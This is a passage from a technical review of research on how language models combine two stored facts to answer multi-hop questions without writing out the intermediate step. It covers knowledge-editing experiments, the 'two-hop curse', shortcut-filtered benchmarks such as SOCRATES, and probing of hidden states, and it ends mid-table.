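On single facts alone, the models stored about 1.6 bits per parameter rather than 2. On two-hop questions, the estimates that assumed two functions fit the 2-bit limit far better than the estimates for the other two algorithms. The two-function estimates were well below the limit in models too small to learn much, came close to it in larger ones, and levelled off as the models approached perfect answers. When the models wrote the bridge first, they stored more than two functions would allow and came close to the limit for one reused function. A written bridge lets the second lookup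 start again from the first layer, so one copy of each fact should be enough.

The measurements can't show that the models store exactly two copies. If the limit for these models is 1.6 bits, an estimate close to 2 suggests that they store somewhat less than two full copies. The researchers also point out that they are testing two assumptions together, the storage limit and the algorithm. But a table would need 8.5 times as many items as two functions, so the researchers can easily distinguish the two with this method. Results for models with 12 layers were similar but less consistent, possibly because the researchers had tuned the training for four layers.

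Accuracy on unseen questions gives separate evidence. The researchers created seven held-out sets by removing certain two-hop questions from training while keeping all the single-fact questions:

- all questions with a particular first entity, such as Bob
- all questions with a particular first relation, such as mother
- all questions with a particular bridge entity
- all questions with a particular final attribute, such as boss
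- all questions with a particular first fact, such as Bob's mother
- all questions with a particular second fact, such as her boss
- particular complete questions, such as Bob's mother's boss

Models that answered directly could handle only the last set, where each fact had appeared in the same position in other two-hop questions. They did no better than guessing on the other six, as expected with two functions. Models that wrote the bridge first always handled unseen second facts but never unseen first entities. Results for the other sets varied between training runs. Writing the bridge therefore removed the need for a later copy of each fact, but it didn't let the models use every fact in every position. Johnston and colleagues suspect that the models also learned which words tend to appear in which position.

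The failure on unseen first facts seems to conflict with the result of Ye and colleagues, whose model eventually learned to use them. The wording of the questions may explain the difference. In their data, a two-hop question begins with the words of a single fact, so training on that fact also trains the first hop. Johnston and colleagues' models name Bob's mother only after the end of "What was Bob's mother?", but to answer a two-hop question they need to recall her earlier in the sentence.

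In another experiment, the researchers gave each person only 4 relations and 4 properties. With these numbers, a table needs 32 items per person and two functions need 16, so composing saves much less. A single two-hop question also had 2.5 times as much influence on training as a single-fact question. Some small models memorized two-hop answers until they ran out of space, barely learned the single facts, and failed on every held-out set. The amount they stored matched the estimate for a table. Johnston and colleagues think these models got stuck because they would have had to lose memorized answers before they could learn the single facts.

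### Probes that did not find the bridge

Johnston and colleagues also trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, to predict the bridge's name from the models' hidden states. The name was no easier to predict in models that combined facts than in models that memorized answers. One might expect a difference, because a model that first finds Bob's mother and then her boss could have his mother's name in its hidden states between the two steps.

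In the largest model in the probing test, with 13.6 million parameters, the best probe for the bridge at the relation's tokens had a loss of 3.81, compared with 6.47 for an uninformed guess. A probe for an arbitrary relation of the first person did almost as well, with a loss of 3.82. The model's state therefore contained information about many people connected with the first person, and the bridge was barely easier to recover than the others.

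Unlike the logit lens, these probes can learn any linear encoding of the name, so their failure is harder to dismiss. But the model doesn't need to represent the bridge by name. Names in this world are random, and a state could identify Bob's mother well enough to look up her boss without containing her first name in a form that a linear probe can read. Unlike Wang and colleagues' model, these models never had to output the bridge in the middle of a two-hop question. Ye and colleagues had also already found a model that could use a bridge it could no longer name.

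Measuring storage avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how the model encodes the bridge. But it gives only a total for the whole model, so it can't show which layers hold the copies or whether the model uses them one after the other. Researchers would need an intervention such as patching to test that. To measure storage, they also need to know exactly how much information the training data contain, which Johnston and colleagues see as a major obstacle for models trained on ordinary text.

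### Editing a fact

If a pretrained model has two copies of a fact, changing only the earlier copy should change its answer to the single-fact question but leave many two-hop answers as they were. Researchers can test this with knowledge editing, which changes a fact by adjusting a model's parameters directly. ROME, the method that Meng and colleagues introduced along with causal tracing, changes the weights $W$ of one MLP layer so that

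$$(W + \Delta W)k = v^*$$

where $k$ is the layer's internal activation for the subject, such as Spain, and $v^*$ is a vector that makes the model output the new object. Their later method, MEMIT, spreads many edits over several layers.

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edited models can use their new facts to answer multi-hop questions. They built questions of two to four hops from facts that GPT-J could recall, then changed one to four of the facts behind each question. After ROME edits, GPT-J recalled 88.3% of the new facts but answered only 7.4% of the multi-hop questions correctly, compared with 40.5% before editing. MEMIT did better on single facts (96.2%) but no better on multi-hop questions (7.0%). A multi-hop question counted as correct if the model answered any of three phrasings correctly.

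Storing each fact twice can't be the only reason for this. If it were, accuracy should recover almost completely when the model writes out each step, because the model can then use the edited copy for every hop. With ROME, accuracy rose only to 19.9%, about half the 39.5% that the unedited model reached when writing out its steps. The edits may also have damaged other facts, or worked only for certain phrasings.

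Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) run a more specific test in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, separating two-hop questions by the position of the edited fact. In one of their examples, an edit changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. The edited fact is the first hop in a question about the mayor of Spain's capital, and the second hop in a question about the capital of the country that contains Barcelona. They edited GPT-J with PMET, a method that also changes MLP layers. The model then answered 64.3% of ordinary questions correctly when the edited fact was the first hop, but 2.9% when it was the second.

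In a larger test that included longer chains, the researchers asked questions that needed the edited fact after the first hop. The model gave the old answer 41.9% of the time after the edit, compared with 44.3% before. It gave the new answer 6.5% of the time, no more than before the edit. So the edit left the model's answers to these questions almost unchanged rather than just confusing it, even though it could use the new fact when asked about it directly.

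Zhang, Li and colleagues then added a second edit to deeper layers, using prompts in which the edited fact was the second hop. On the same group of questions, correct answers rose to 33.4% and old answers fell to 24.3%. In a separate comparison, the model answered 28.4% of multi-hop questions correctly with the full method. Accuracy was 15.1% when the second edit changed the earlier layers instead, and 17.7% when it changed the deeper layers with single-fact prompts, so both the layers and the prompts mattered. Some of the improvement may come from the prompts themselves, since they are two-hop questions built from the benchmark's own facts.

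### More copies in more layers

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used ROME to put a changed fact into different layers of GPT-J, a 28-layer model. The table shows some of the results. The fourth column gives accuracy on reworded single-fact questions about the edited second hop. The last column comes from a separate test of whether related facts stayed the same.

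| Layers edited | Two-hop accuracy, first hop edited | Two-hop accuracy, second hop edited | Recall of the edited second hop | Related facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% | 72.1% | 69.3% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% | 52.6% | 65.6% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 28.1% | 65.6% |
| 5, 20 | 27.5% | 6.4% | 60.7% | 60.8% |
| 5, 10, 15, 20 | 25.4% | 16.2% | 88.9% | 38.8% |
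| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 91.6% | 17.0% |

In the single-layer results, edits to early layers work better for first hops and edits to late layers work better for second hops, as the two-copies argument predicts. The model recalls the late-layer edits poorly, which makes the advantage of late layers more striking. Two-hop accuracy is more than a third of single-fact recall at layer 20, but only about a twentieth at layer 5.

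The results for several layers are harder to explain. A copy in layer 5 and another in layer 20 should cover both hops, but accuracy for second-hop edits was only 6.4%, lower than with layer 20 alone. A late edit may often fail because ROME links the new fact to the activation the subject produces when the prompt names it. A two-hop question doesn't name the bridge, so the bridge may produce a different activation that doesn't trigger the edit. He, Chen and colleagues found that edits to late layers also worked poorly on single-fact questions when the wording changed.

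Editing six layers raised accuracy for second-hop edits to 39.8%, but this figure probably overstates how well the model combined facts. The researchers found that the model tended to give the edited answer regardless of the question, and it could score well that way because the edited answer is correct when the edited fact is the second hop. When the edited fact was the first hop, the right answer was a different entity, and accuracy fell slightly as the researchers added copies. The model's text also became much more repetitive.

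### How far this applies to large models

The evidence for two copies is strong in small transformers trained on random facts. Storage measurements and tests on unseen questions both support it, and training the upper layers on the missing facts repairs much of the failure. For large pretrained models, the most direct evidence comes from editing experiments, and the detailed results by layer come mostly from GPT-J, a 2021 model. Zhang, Li and colleagues report that their editing method also improves newer models, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to GPT-J, but the improvement doesn't show how many copies a model has.

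An old answer can also survive an edit if the model directly associates Barcelona with Madrid, because it can then answer the question about the capital without using any fact about Spain. However, Zhang, Li and colleagues found signs that GPT-J uses the bridge. At the last token, the bridge was most visible in layers 15 to 17 and the answer in layers 21 to 24. Weakening the bridge in layers 17 to 19 made the right answer less likely, while weakening an unrelated word had no such effect.

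They conclude that the second lookup happens in deeper MLP layers, but their test of those layers is less convincing. It removes the bridge from an MLP layer's output and reads the probability of the answer from the altered output. This can show that the bridge and the answer appear together, but not that the layer used the bridge to find the answer. Geva and colleagues also found that attention parameters store some links between subjects and attributes, so the surviving copy need not be in an MLP layer.

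Yang and colleagues found clearer evidence for the first hop than for the second in LLaMA 2. Wang and colleagues suggest that missing copies of facts in later layers could explain this difference. The back-patching results are also consistent with this explanation, though extra steps of computation could explain them as well.

A large model may not need two copies of every fact. Many ordinary questions follow a fixed order, such as from a song to its performer to the performer's birthplace. One copy of each fact could be enough for these questions if the facts needed first are stored in earlier layers. Duplication would matter most for relations such as spouse or friend, which can come first in one question and second in another.

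If the copies were completely separate, editing only the later one would change two-hop answers but not single-fact answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues nearly tested this when they left out the edit to the earlier layers. Multi-hop accuracy was 23.1%, but the model also gave the new answer to 66.6% of single-fact questions. Single-fact questions pass through the deeper layers too, so an edit there can override what the model found earlier.

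## Why do models that know both facts often fail to combine them?

An edited model can fail a two-hop question because it still stores the old fact somewhere. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this complication by teaching pretrained models facts about invented people. They made up 693 triplets, each with a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city named Showing.

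They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these facts, meaning they trained the finished models further on a small set of new text. For 450 triplets, the training data included the single facts and the two-hop question, answered once with the bridge written out and once with the city alone. For the other 243, it included only the single facts. Every question came in 30 phrasings, which made 68,580 training examples. The researchers then asked the two-hop questions about the 243 triplets, whose answers the models could not have memorized.

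All four models recalled the single facts accurately and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the bridge. When they had to name the city immediately, they did no better than chance. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers also measured the loss, which is high when a model gives the right answer a low probability. It stayed about as high as the loss on answers shuffled at random among the questions, so the models did not favour the right city even slightly. The paper's first version was titled *The Two-Hop Curse*, and other researchers now use that name for the failure.

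This result is expected given the experiments with small transformers. The tested second facts never served as the second hop of a training question, and Ye and colleagues' model always failed under that condition. The ratio of composed to single facts was also only 0.5, since each demonstrated triplet adds one composed fact and two single ones. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that this may have put too little pressure on the models to learn to compose. Still, models of this size might have learned a general ability to combine facts during pretraining, but if they did, it did not extend to these facts.

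### Storing the facts in the right order

Balesni and colleagues point out that storing facts in the wrong order, with the second fact in lower layers than the first, can't be the only problem. If a model stored its facts in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, and it should answer about half of the questions correctly.

They also tested the idea by training Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, in stages. They taught it the first-hop facts while only layers 0 to 12 could change, then the second-hop facts while only layers 12 to 24 could change, and then the two-hop questions with all layers free. They went through the stages twice to reduce forgetting. The loss on unseen two-hop questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance, and accuracy did not recover. Training in stages also weakened the model's recall of single facts, though it still recalled some.

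The researchers had put the second fact in later layers, as the two-copies argument requires, but the model still failed. One possible reason is that a model can store a fact in one layer and finish retrieving it in a later one. If attention extracts attributes as Geva and colleagues found, Llama might have stored Hay as one of Russ's attributes below layer 12 but selected Hay only around layer 20, after most of the layers that held Hay's birthplace.

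How layers 12 to 24 learned the second fact may also matter. They learned it from questions that name Hay, but a two-hop question contains only "Russ's spouse". As with the late edits to GPT-J, the state at the end of that phrase may not trigger the stored fact.

The experiment shows that training the facts into the right layers is not enough for the model to combine them. It doesn't show that the model retrieved the first fact in time, or in a form that the later layers could use.

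### Rewarding the model for representing the bridge

In their second repair, Balesni and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{bridge}}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting text. The second is low when the hidden state at the end of the phrase "Russ's spouse", after layer 10, represents Hay. The researchers tried two definitions of "represents". In the logit-lens version, the state has to give "Hay" a high probability under the logit lens. In the embed-lens version, it has to point in the same direction as the model's input embedding of "Hay".

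Neither version raised latent accuracy above chance. The added loss fell to zero on the training questions but stayed close to the level of guessing on the test questions. The model had learned which bridge to represent for each training question, but not how to find the bridge for a new one. The repair therefore failed at the first hop, so it does not show whether the second hop would have worked if the model had represented the bridge. Balesni and colleagues also note that their loss rewards the model for representing the bridge but not for using it.

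### Conditions that work

Llama 3 8B did answer some two-hop questions when both facts about a triplet always appeared in the same training document. It still did so when sentences about the couple's heights and love of climbing separated the facts. Accuracy was lower when facts about three other triplets came in between, and it fell to chance with ten, although the loss remained better than chance.

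The model may have succeeded without using a bridge. When it learns to predict "Showing" in a document that has just mentioned Russ, it can associate Russ with Showing directly, as Balesni and colleagues themselves suggest. The same could be true of many real facts that appear together in one text.

Llama also succeeded without fine-tuning when the prompt listed the facts about the tested triplet and ten other triplets in random order, so that it could read both facts instead of recalling them.

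In the most informative success, a model combined an invented fact with a real one. The researchers created 17 sets of about 20 facts connecting fictional people with real entities, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala." They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on these facts alone, then asked questions that referred to the real entity without naming it, such as who created Nadia's favorite programming language. Llama had learned in pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala, but no text could have linked him to Nadia.

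Llama recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and answered about 65% of the questions about the real entities, but it answered only about 20% of the two-hop questions without writing anything first. Balesni and colleagues call that 20% definitive evidence of latent two-hop reasoning. A direct association between head and answer could hardly explain it, though a name can occasionally hint at the answer (Virtanen is a Finnish surname, which would help with a question about Nadia's country of birth). But 20% is less than a third of the roughly 65% the model could have reached if it had always used what it knew about the entity.

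The researchers conclude that models can combine separately learned facts as long as one of them comes from pretraining. In their experiment, the pretrained fact always came second, the position where Ye and colleagues' model could not use an unfamiliar fact.

### The same entity in two forms

Balesni and colleagues propose that the model represents the bridge differently when it is the answer to the first fact than when it is the subject of the second. When the model learns "Russ's spouse is Hay", it learns to produce a state from which the last layers can output the word "Hay". When it learns "Hay was born in Showing", it learns to look up a city from the state that reading "Hay" produces. Nothing in this training makes the two states alike, so in a two-hop question the second lookup may fail when it has to use the output of the first. Writing the bridge down solves the problem, because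 the model then reads "Hay" and produces the state that the second lookup needs.

Work on small models supports this idea. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* describes a patching test on a GPT-2 model trained from scratch on single facts. In terms of the earlier example, the researchers replaced the hidden state at "Lennon" in "Lennon spouse" with the one at "performer" in "Imagine performer". The model had learned both facts but never answered "Ono".

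The researchers then added identity examples (the "identity bridge" of the title), which map "Lennon" to "Lennon" and contain no new fact. With these examples, the model could answer two-hop questions without having trained on any. When the researchers removed or scrambled some of the identity examples, accuracy closely followed the share left intact.

The paper proves why this works for a very simple model with one layer and no selective attention. Each input token $x$ has a row of scores, one for each possible output, and the model adds up the rows of the tokens in the question:

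$$f(\text{Imagine, performer, spouse}) = W_{\text{Imagine}} + W_{\text{performer}} + W_{\text{spouse}}$$

The row for "spouse" raises the score of every entity that can be a final answer, so the row for "Imagine" has to single out Ono. The single fact "Imagine performer" requires that row to favor Lennon, but no training example requires it to favor Ono. The row for "Lennon" must favor Ono because of the fact about his spouse, and it must also favor Lennon if training includes identity examples.

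The rows for "Imagine" and "Lennon" now both have a high score for Lennon. Gradient descent, the usual method of training, tends towards a table of scores built from few independent patterns, which in the proof is the table with the smallest nuclear norm that still fits the data. Reusing Lennon's pattern for "Imagine" is simpler than learning a separate one, and Lennon's pattern includes Ono. According to the theorem, with enough entities and one relation for each hop, the right answer then gets the highest score on every unseen two-hop question. A second theorem shows that without identity examples, the right answer never gets the highest score on these questions.

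This model has learned to associate "Imagine" directly with Ono, rather than looking up one fact and then the other. That is a shortcut, even though no training text connected the two. The researchers make this point too, and they think standard transformers tend to do the same. If each song had links to several people, the row for "Imagine" would favor several spouses, and the sum would not reliably single out the right one. This fits what happened when the researchers increased the number of first relations from one to nine. Accuracy, which had been nearly perfect with one relation, fell in the simple model, GPT-2, and 12-layer models built like LLaMA, Qwen3 and Gemma.

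Stronger weight decay, or starting from smaller random parameters, restored much of the lost accuracy in GPT-2. In those models, the state after "Imagine performer" also moved closer to the state after "Lennon", as expected if the model treats the phrase as another name for him.

*Feature Resemblance* has a similar limitation. GPT-2 answered 99.7% of its two-hop test questions after training with identity examples and none after training without them. But the test questions leave out the first relation, so the prompt is equivalent to "Imagine spouse". To answer "Ono", the model has to treat the song as if it were Lennon. Its states for the head and bridge entities were nearly identical after training with identity examples (a cosine similarity of 0.96) and unrelated after training without them (0.02). The experiment shows that a fact can transfer between entities with similar representations,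 but not that the model performs two lookups.

This account is harder to apply to large models. The identity bridge paper suggests that pretraining already provides something like identity examples, since models learn to copy and repeat text. But Balesni and colleagues' fine-tuning data also provided something like them. When asked where Hay was born, the model had to answer "Hay was born in Showing", which requires it to read "Hay" and output "Hay". It still failed the question about Russ's spouse. A pretrained model can probably repeat a name using a general copying skill unrelated to what it knows about the person.

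The same researchers fine-tuned pretrained models on single facts and then used prompts that skip the first relation, such as one that asks in which city a novel was born. After fine-tuning, the probability of the correct answer rose markedly for questions that a model had newly learned to answer, but only a little for those it still got wrong. They interpret this as a direct link between the head (here, the novel) and the answer. The model may instead treat the prompt as a question about the author and recall the author's birthplace through the usual two steps.

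### Writing a fact the way the model reads it

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tests the mismatch hypothesis in large pretrained models, using facts whose bridge is an entity the model already knows. Suppose a model learns by fine-tuning that Lena Hart is now a citizen of Japan. It can then state her country, but when asked who the head of state of her country is, it often names her old country's head of state or answers "Japan".

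To find where the second lookup needs the bridge, Shi took the model's hidden state for an entity from a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Japan", and put it at the end of a phrase like "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart". In Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, inserting the state somewhere between layers 2 and 10 helped, but inserting it in late layers failed. Attention kept using the bridge until about layer 24.

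Fine-tuning hardly changed the bridge in these layers. At layer 24, the state at the end of the phrase was closer to the new country than to the old one in 23% of questions before fine-tuning and 38% afterwards. When Shi replaced this state with the model's own state for the new entity, accuracy in the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models rose from 21–28% to about 55%. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20% accuracy. The models could therefore still perform the second lookup when given the right bridge in the right form.

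Shi's training method, LEGIBLE, adds a loss that asks for this form directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d(s)) - e_t(o) \rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o) \rVert^2}$$

Here $h_t(d(s))$ is the state at layer $t$ at the end of a description such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", and $e_t(o)$ is the original model's state at the same layer after reading "Japan" in the neutral sentence. Another term keeps the states for other people's countries from changing. The training data contain no two-hop questions.

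On 213 questions whose edited fact leads to an unedited one, each of three models answered 30% correctly after plain fine-tuning. With LEGIBLE, Qwen2.5 7B answered 71%, Llama 3 8B 62% and Qwen3 8B 63%. Before any editing, the models answered 51% to 54% of the corresponding questions about the original facts, and Shi concludes that they combined new facts more often than facts they already knew. But the two sets of questions have different bridges and answers, so some of the difference may come from easier second facts. The scoring was also lenient, accepting any text that contained the right name. When Shi rejected answers that also named the bridge or the old answer, LEGIBLE's scores fell to 45% to 53%, but the unedited models' scores fell further, to 30% to 37%.

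Shi also repeated Balesni and colleagues' test with invented people and real entities. The table gives two-hop accuracy without written steps.

| Training | What the added loss asks the bridge to resemble | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | No added loss | 17% | 11% |
| Embed lens | The entity's name as an input word | 17% | 11% |
| Logit lens | The entity's name as an output word | 22% | 20% |
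| LEGIBLE | The state after reading the entity | 49% | 41% |
| Second hop asked with the entity named | (upper limit) | 67% | 66% |

Balesni and colleagues had already tried the two lens losses, but their model also had to find the right bridge for facts to which the loss had never been applied. Shi removed that difficulty by applying each loss to the facts under test, and the lens losses still helped little. The most direct evidence that the form of the bridge matters comes from another comparison, on the 213 questions, in which Shi kept the layer, strength and descriptions the same and changed only the target. Accuracy was 62% to 71% with the state after reading the entity, 22% to 23% with the output word and 25% to 27% with the input word.

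The mismatch varies in degree, which may explain why ordinary fine-tuning sometimes works. With training methods that never set the bridge to this form, models answered 36% to 45% of the questions where the bridge resembled the new entity in most of the relevant layers, and 14% to 24% of the rest.

Facts learned in pretraining may have the same problem. Shi selected two-hop questions for which Qwen2.5 7B already knew both facts, then used LEGIBLE to retrain the model on the first fact without adding any information. Accuracy rose from 75% to 89%, whereas plain fine-tuning on the same text lowered it to 57%. All of these results come from a single preprint, and the largest model tested has 14 billion parameters.

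### Why facts from pretraining combine more easily

Many of the pretraining sentences about a real entity such as Scala mention it indirectly or combine several facts about it. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* argues that a model needs this kind of exposure to an entity before it can combine facts about it. The paper uses 100,000 invented people, split into two equal groups, and each person's friend and enemy come from that person's own group. People in the second group therefore never appear in a two-hop statement, whether as head, bridge or answer.

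With the best mixture of training text, the model answered 60% of the two-hop questions about exposed people (the first group) and none about the others (the second group), counting only questions for which it could answer both hops separately. Without added two-hop statements in pretraining, models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters all answered only 1% of the two-hop questions about the second group, even after fine-tuning on two-hop questions about the first. A small model built like Llama gave much the same result.

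The 60% is lower than the 76% for all questions about exposed people, and the same was true of every mixture that worked. If the model were recalling one fact after another, it should do better when it knows both facts than when it may be missing either. Some of the right answers therefore probably came from direct associations. The model could learn these from the added text, which includes sentences such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" that link Marcus to Ashford without naming the friend. The researchers conclude that the added text taught associations tied to particular people rather than a reusable way of composing facts.

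The experiment can't show which part of the exposure matters, because in the second group both the head and the bridge lacked exposure. In the test with Nadia and Scala, Llama sometimes combined the new fact about Nadia with what it had already learned about Scala, even though Nadia had never appeared in a composed fact. Exposure therefore seems to matter more for the bridge and the second fact than for the head, which agrees with the results of Ye and colleagues.

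Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt, whose set-up Balesni and colleagues adapted for that test, offer a related explanation in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (2025). They argue that models draw conclusions from newly learned facts using structures acquired in pretraining. On this account, Llama would already have had what it needed to get from Scala to its creator, and fine-tuning only had to connect Nadia with Scala. Two invented facts would give those structures no familiar entity to work on. Balesni and colleagues caution that the original results cover only one type of entity, with links such as person to city, but their 17 sets extend the finding to many others.

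### Missing copy, mismatched form or lack of exposure

For small transformers trained from scratch on random facts, the lack of a copy of the second fact in the later layers explains the failures well. It explains less about the fine-tuned Llama, which failed even after Balesni and colleagues had trained the second facts into later layers. One could equally say that Llama had a copy but received the bridge entity in a form that couldn't trigger it, or that it lacked a copy the first lookup could reach. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had more success in a small model when they trained the upper layers on hidden states instead of words, which suggests that the copy's location and the form of its input both have to be right.

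Shi's results favor the mismatch explanation without ruling out a missing copy. A state inserted at layer 5 has the right form, but it also enters early enough to pass through lower layers that may hold the only copy of the second fact. Comparing targets at a fixed layer avoids most of this problem, but not all of it, because training towards a target at layer 24 also changes the layers below. With LEGIBLE, the bridge began to resemble the new entity from layer 8 onwards.

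Lack of exposure is a different kind of explanation because it concerns the training data rather than what goes wrong inside the model. Exposure could help by creating a later copy, by bringing the two forms of the bridge together or by teaching direct associations. But exposure can't be a strict requirement for every fact, because LEGIBLE reached 49% on invented people without any two-hop examples. The second facts in that test came from Llama's pretraining, though, where many of them may have appeared in composed form.

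So far LEGIBLE has worked only with bridges that the model knew before fine-tuning. In the Russ and Hay example, the original model's state after reading "Hay" contains nothing about a person born in Showing. One could first teach the model both facts and then train its state at "Russ's spouse" to match the fine-tuned model's state after reading "Hay". If the model then answered "Showing", it must already have stored the second fact where it could use it, and the obstacle would have been the form or timing of the bridge.

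## When do models skip the intermediate entity, or find the answer first?

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without combining two facts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of naming the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. With serial recall, the model would first retrieve the bridge entity, 1984, and then the United States, because Los Angeles hosted the Games that year.

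But the model may also have linked the head entity directly with the answer. Johansson is American, so many texts mention her together with the United States, and a page about American events in 1984 might list both her birth and the Games. The other kind of shortcut links the relation with the answer. "United States" often follows words like "the country of", so a model could predict it without using Johansson or the year. Either shortcut would give the right answer even if the model had not learned her birth year.

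Tianjie Ju and others, cited by Pan and colleagues, traced failures of knowledge editing to neurons that link the first entity of a chain directly to the last. Biran and colleagues' screen catches many relation shortcuts but misses memorized answers to complete questions.

### Removing the shortcuts

Yang, Kassner and colleagues built SOCRATES, a set of 7,232 two-hop questions that should give models very few shortcuts. They started with about 100,000 questions from Wikidata, choosing well-known facts that people rarely combine in writing. They dropped questions where the head entity's name gives away the bridge, as "University of Washington" gives away the country. To find these, they had two language models guess the country from the name alone. They also dropped questions where the head and the answer have some other obvious connection. This rule excludes the Johansson question, since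 the United States is also her country of birth.

They then searched about 4.8 billion documents from six public training corpora and removed every question whose head and answer appear in the same document, under any of their known names. These corpora stand in for commercial models' training data, which companies rarely publish.

The researchers measure latent composability, the share of two-hop questions a model answers correctly among those for which it knows both single facts. They exclude a question if the model also gets it right when the prompt says only "the person" or "the year", or if the model writes the intermediate entity before the answer.

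To measure how much these precautions matter, they built a second, unfiltered set with nearly the same mix of question types and scored it without the exclusions. Composability, averaged across models, was about three times as high. Some of the difference may come from fame. People who never appear in the same document as the answer are probably less well known, and models may have learned facts about them less thoroughly. But missing knowledge can't explain the difference, because the models still had to answer both single-fact questions correctly.

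The researchers also checked Compositional Celebrities, the question set that Press and colleagues had used to measure the compositionality gap. In 85.3% of its questions, the head and the answer appear together in at least one document in a single large corpus. The figure was 100% for questions about the capital of a celebrity's birth country, but only 21% for questions about the country's name in Urdu. A shared document makes a shortcut possible, but it doesn't show that any model learned or used one. Still, Press and colleagues may have counted some shortcut answers as successes at combining facts, in which case the real gap was larger than they measured.

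### Countries and years

Yang, Kassner and colleagues tested 41 models from nine families on SOCRATES. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both released in 2024, gave the most correct answers, but their results depended heavily on the type of bridge entity.

| Bridge entity | Questions in SOCRATES | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
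| All types | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The overall figures mostly reflect questions whose bridge entity is a year, which make up 96% of the set because the co-occurrence filter removed most of the others. The same models would have looked much better at combining facts on a set with more questions whose bridge entity is a country.

The result for countries is strong but narrow, since 123 of the 166 questions ask for a national anthem, usually that of the country where a university is located. The researchers rechecked these questions with Google Search and removed any whose head and answer appear together on an indexed page. Composability then fell by only 3% of its previous value on average in the five models with enough questions left to measure, so it is hard to attribute the result to texts that mention a university together with an anthem. However, such a filter cannot exclude a direct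 link that a model forms without any text stating it, like those that identity examples produce in small models.

When the bridge entity is a year, even the 6% may overstate how well the models recalled it. Most of these questions ask who won an annual prize in the year somebody was born. A model that recalled only the decade of birth and picked a winner from that decade would answer correctly about one time in ten.

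When GPT-4o wrote out its steps, its composability on the whole set rose to 92.8%, and it rarely got a question wrong that it had answered correctly without them. When Claude failed with written steps, it had written the wrong bridge in 96% of cases. Telling Claude to think step by step without writing anything, and hinting that it should use the person's birth year, left its score at 6.1%. Larger models did slightly better than smaller ones from the same family. On questions where both models knew both facts, GPT-4o was 6.7 percentage points ahead of GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was 2.4 points ahead of Gemini 1.5 Flash.

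The researchers speculate that training text may combine facts about countries more often than facts about years. This would fit the evidence that models can combine facts only after training on text that combines them. The form of the bridge could matter too. In the swapping experiments on newer Claude models, numbers often registered too weakly for a swap to change the answer, but this was rarely true of countries.

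### How often the bridge is represented

If models answer the country questions by serial recall, the bridge should be easier to find in their hidden states on those questions than on the year questions. Yang, Kassner and colleagues tested this with Patchscopes on Mistral 7B, a small open model. They looked for the bridge at the end of phrases such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born", and found it considerably more often when it was a country than when it was a year.

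This supports the idea that models combine facts better when they represent the bridge clearly. But the experiment used a much smaller model than the two that scored above 80%, and it did not test whether the answer depended on the bridge. Patchscopes might also be better at finding countries than years, because its second prompt is a list of names followed by descriptions, and "Cambodia" fits that format more naturally than "1984".

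This experiment compares bridge types, not questions with and without shortcuts, because both groups of questions had passed the filter. Pan and colleagues say it shows that models don't build a bridge at all on questions prone to shortcuts, which goes beyond the evidence.

OLMo 7B allows a more direct check on shortcuts because its developers published all its training data in order, along with 557 intermediate versions of the model. Yang, Kassner and colleagues found 110 questions whose head and answer had never appeared in the same training sequence. For each one, the model knew both facts at some point and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered 13 of these questions correctly at some stage of training, and for 12 of them it first did so only after learning both facts.

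One of these questions asks for the national anthem of the country where Manuel S. Enverga University Foundation is located. OLMo learned that the university is in the Philippines and that the country's anthem is "Lupang Hinirang", and later began to answer the two-hop question. We would expect this order if the model combined the facts. Thirteen questions are too few to establish how common such cases are, but they show that a model can learn to answer two-hop questions from ordinary pretraining without any text that connects the head and the answer.

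### The answer before the first bridge

Liu and colleagues tested whether entities appear in the order that serial recall predicts. They used longer questions, with two to four hops, from MQuAKE, a dataset Zhong and colleagues built to test knowledge editing. For example, a four-hop question might ask for the capital of the country where the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" was born. The chain runs from "Imagine" to Lennon, Ono, Japan and Tokyo. If a model recalls these facts one after another, Lennon should become decodable at "Imagine" before Tokyo becomes decodable at the end of the question.

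The researchers applied Patchscopes to GPT-J (28 layers) and Llama 3 8B (32 layers), using questions where the model correctly answered both the full question and each individual fact. The table gives the average layer at which each entity first became decodable.

| Model | Hops | Correct questions | First bridge at the head entity | Answer at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 233 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
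| GPT-J | 3 | 133 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
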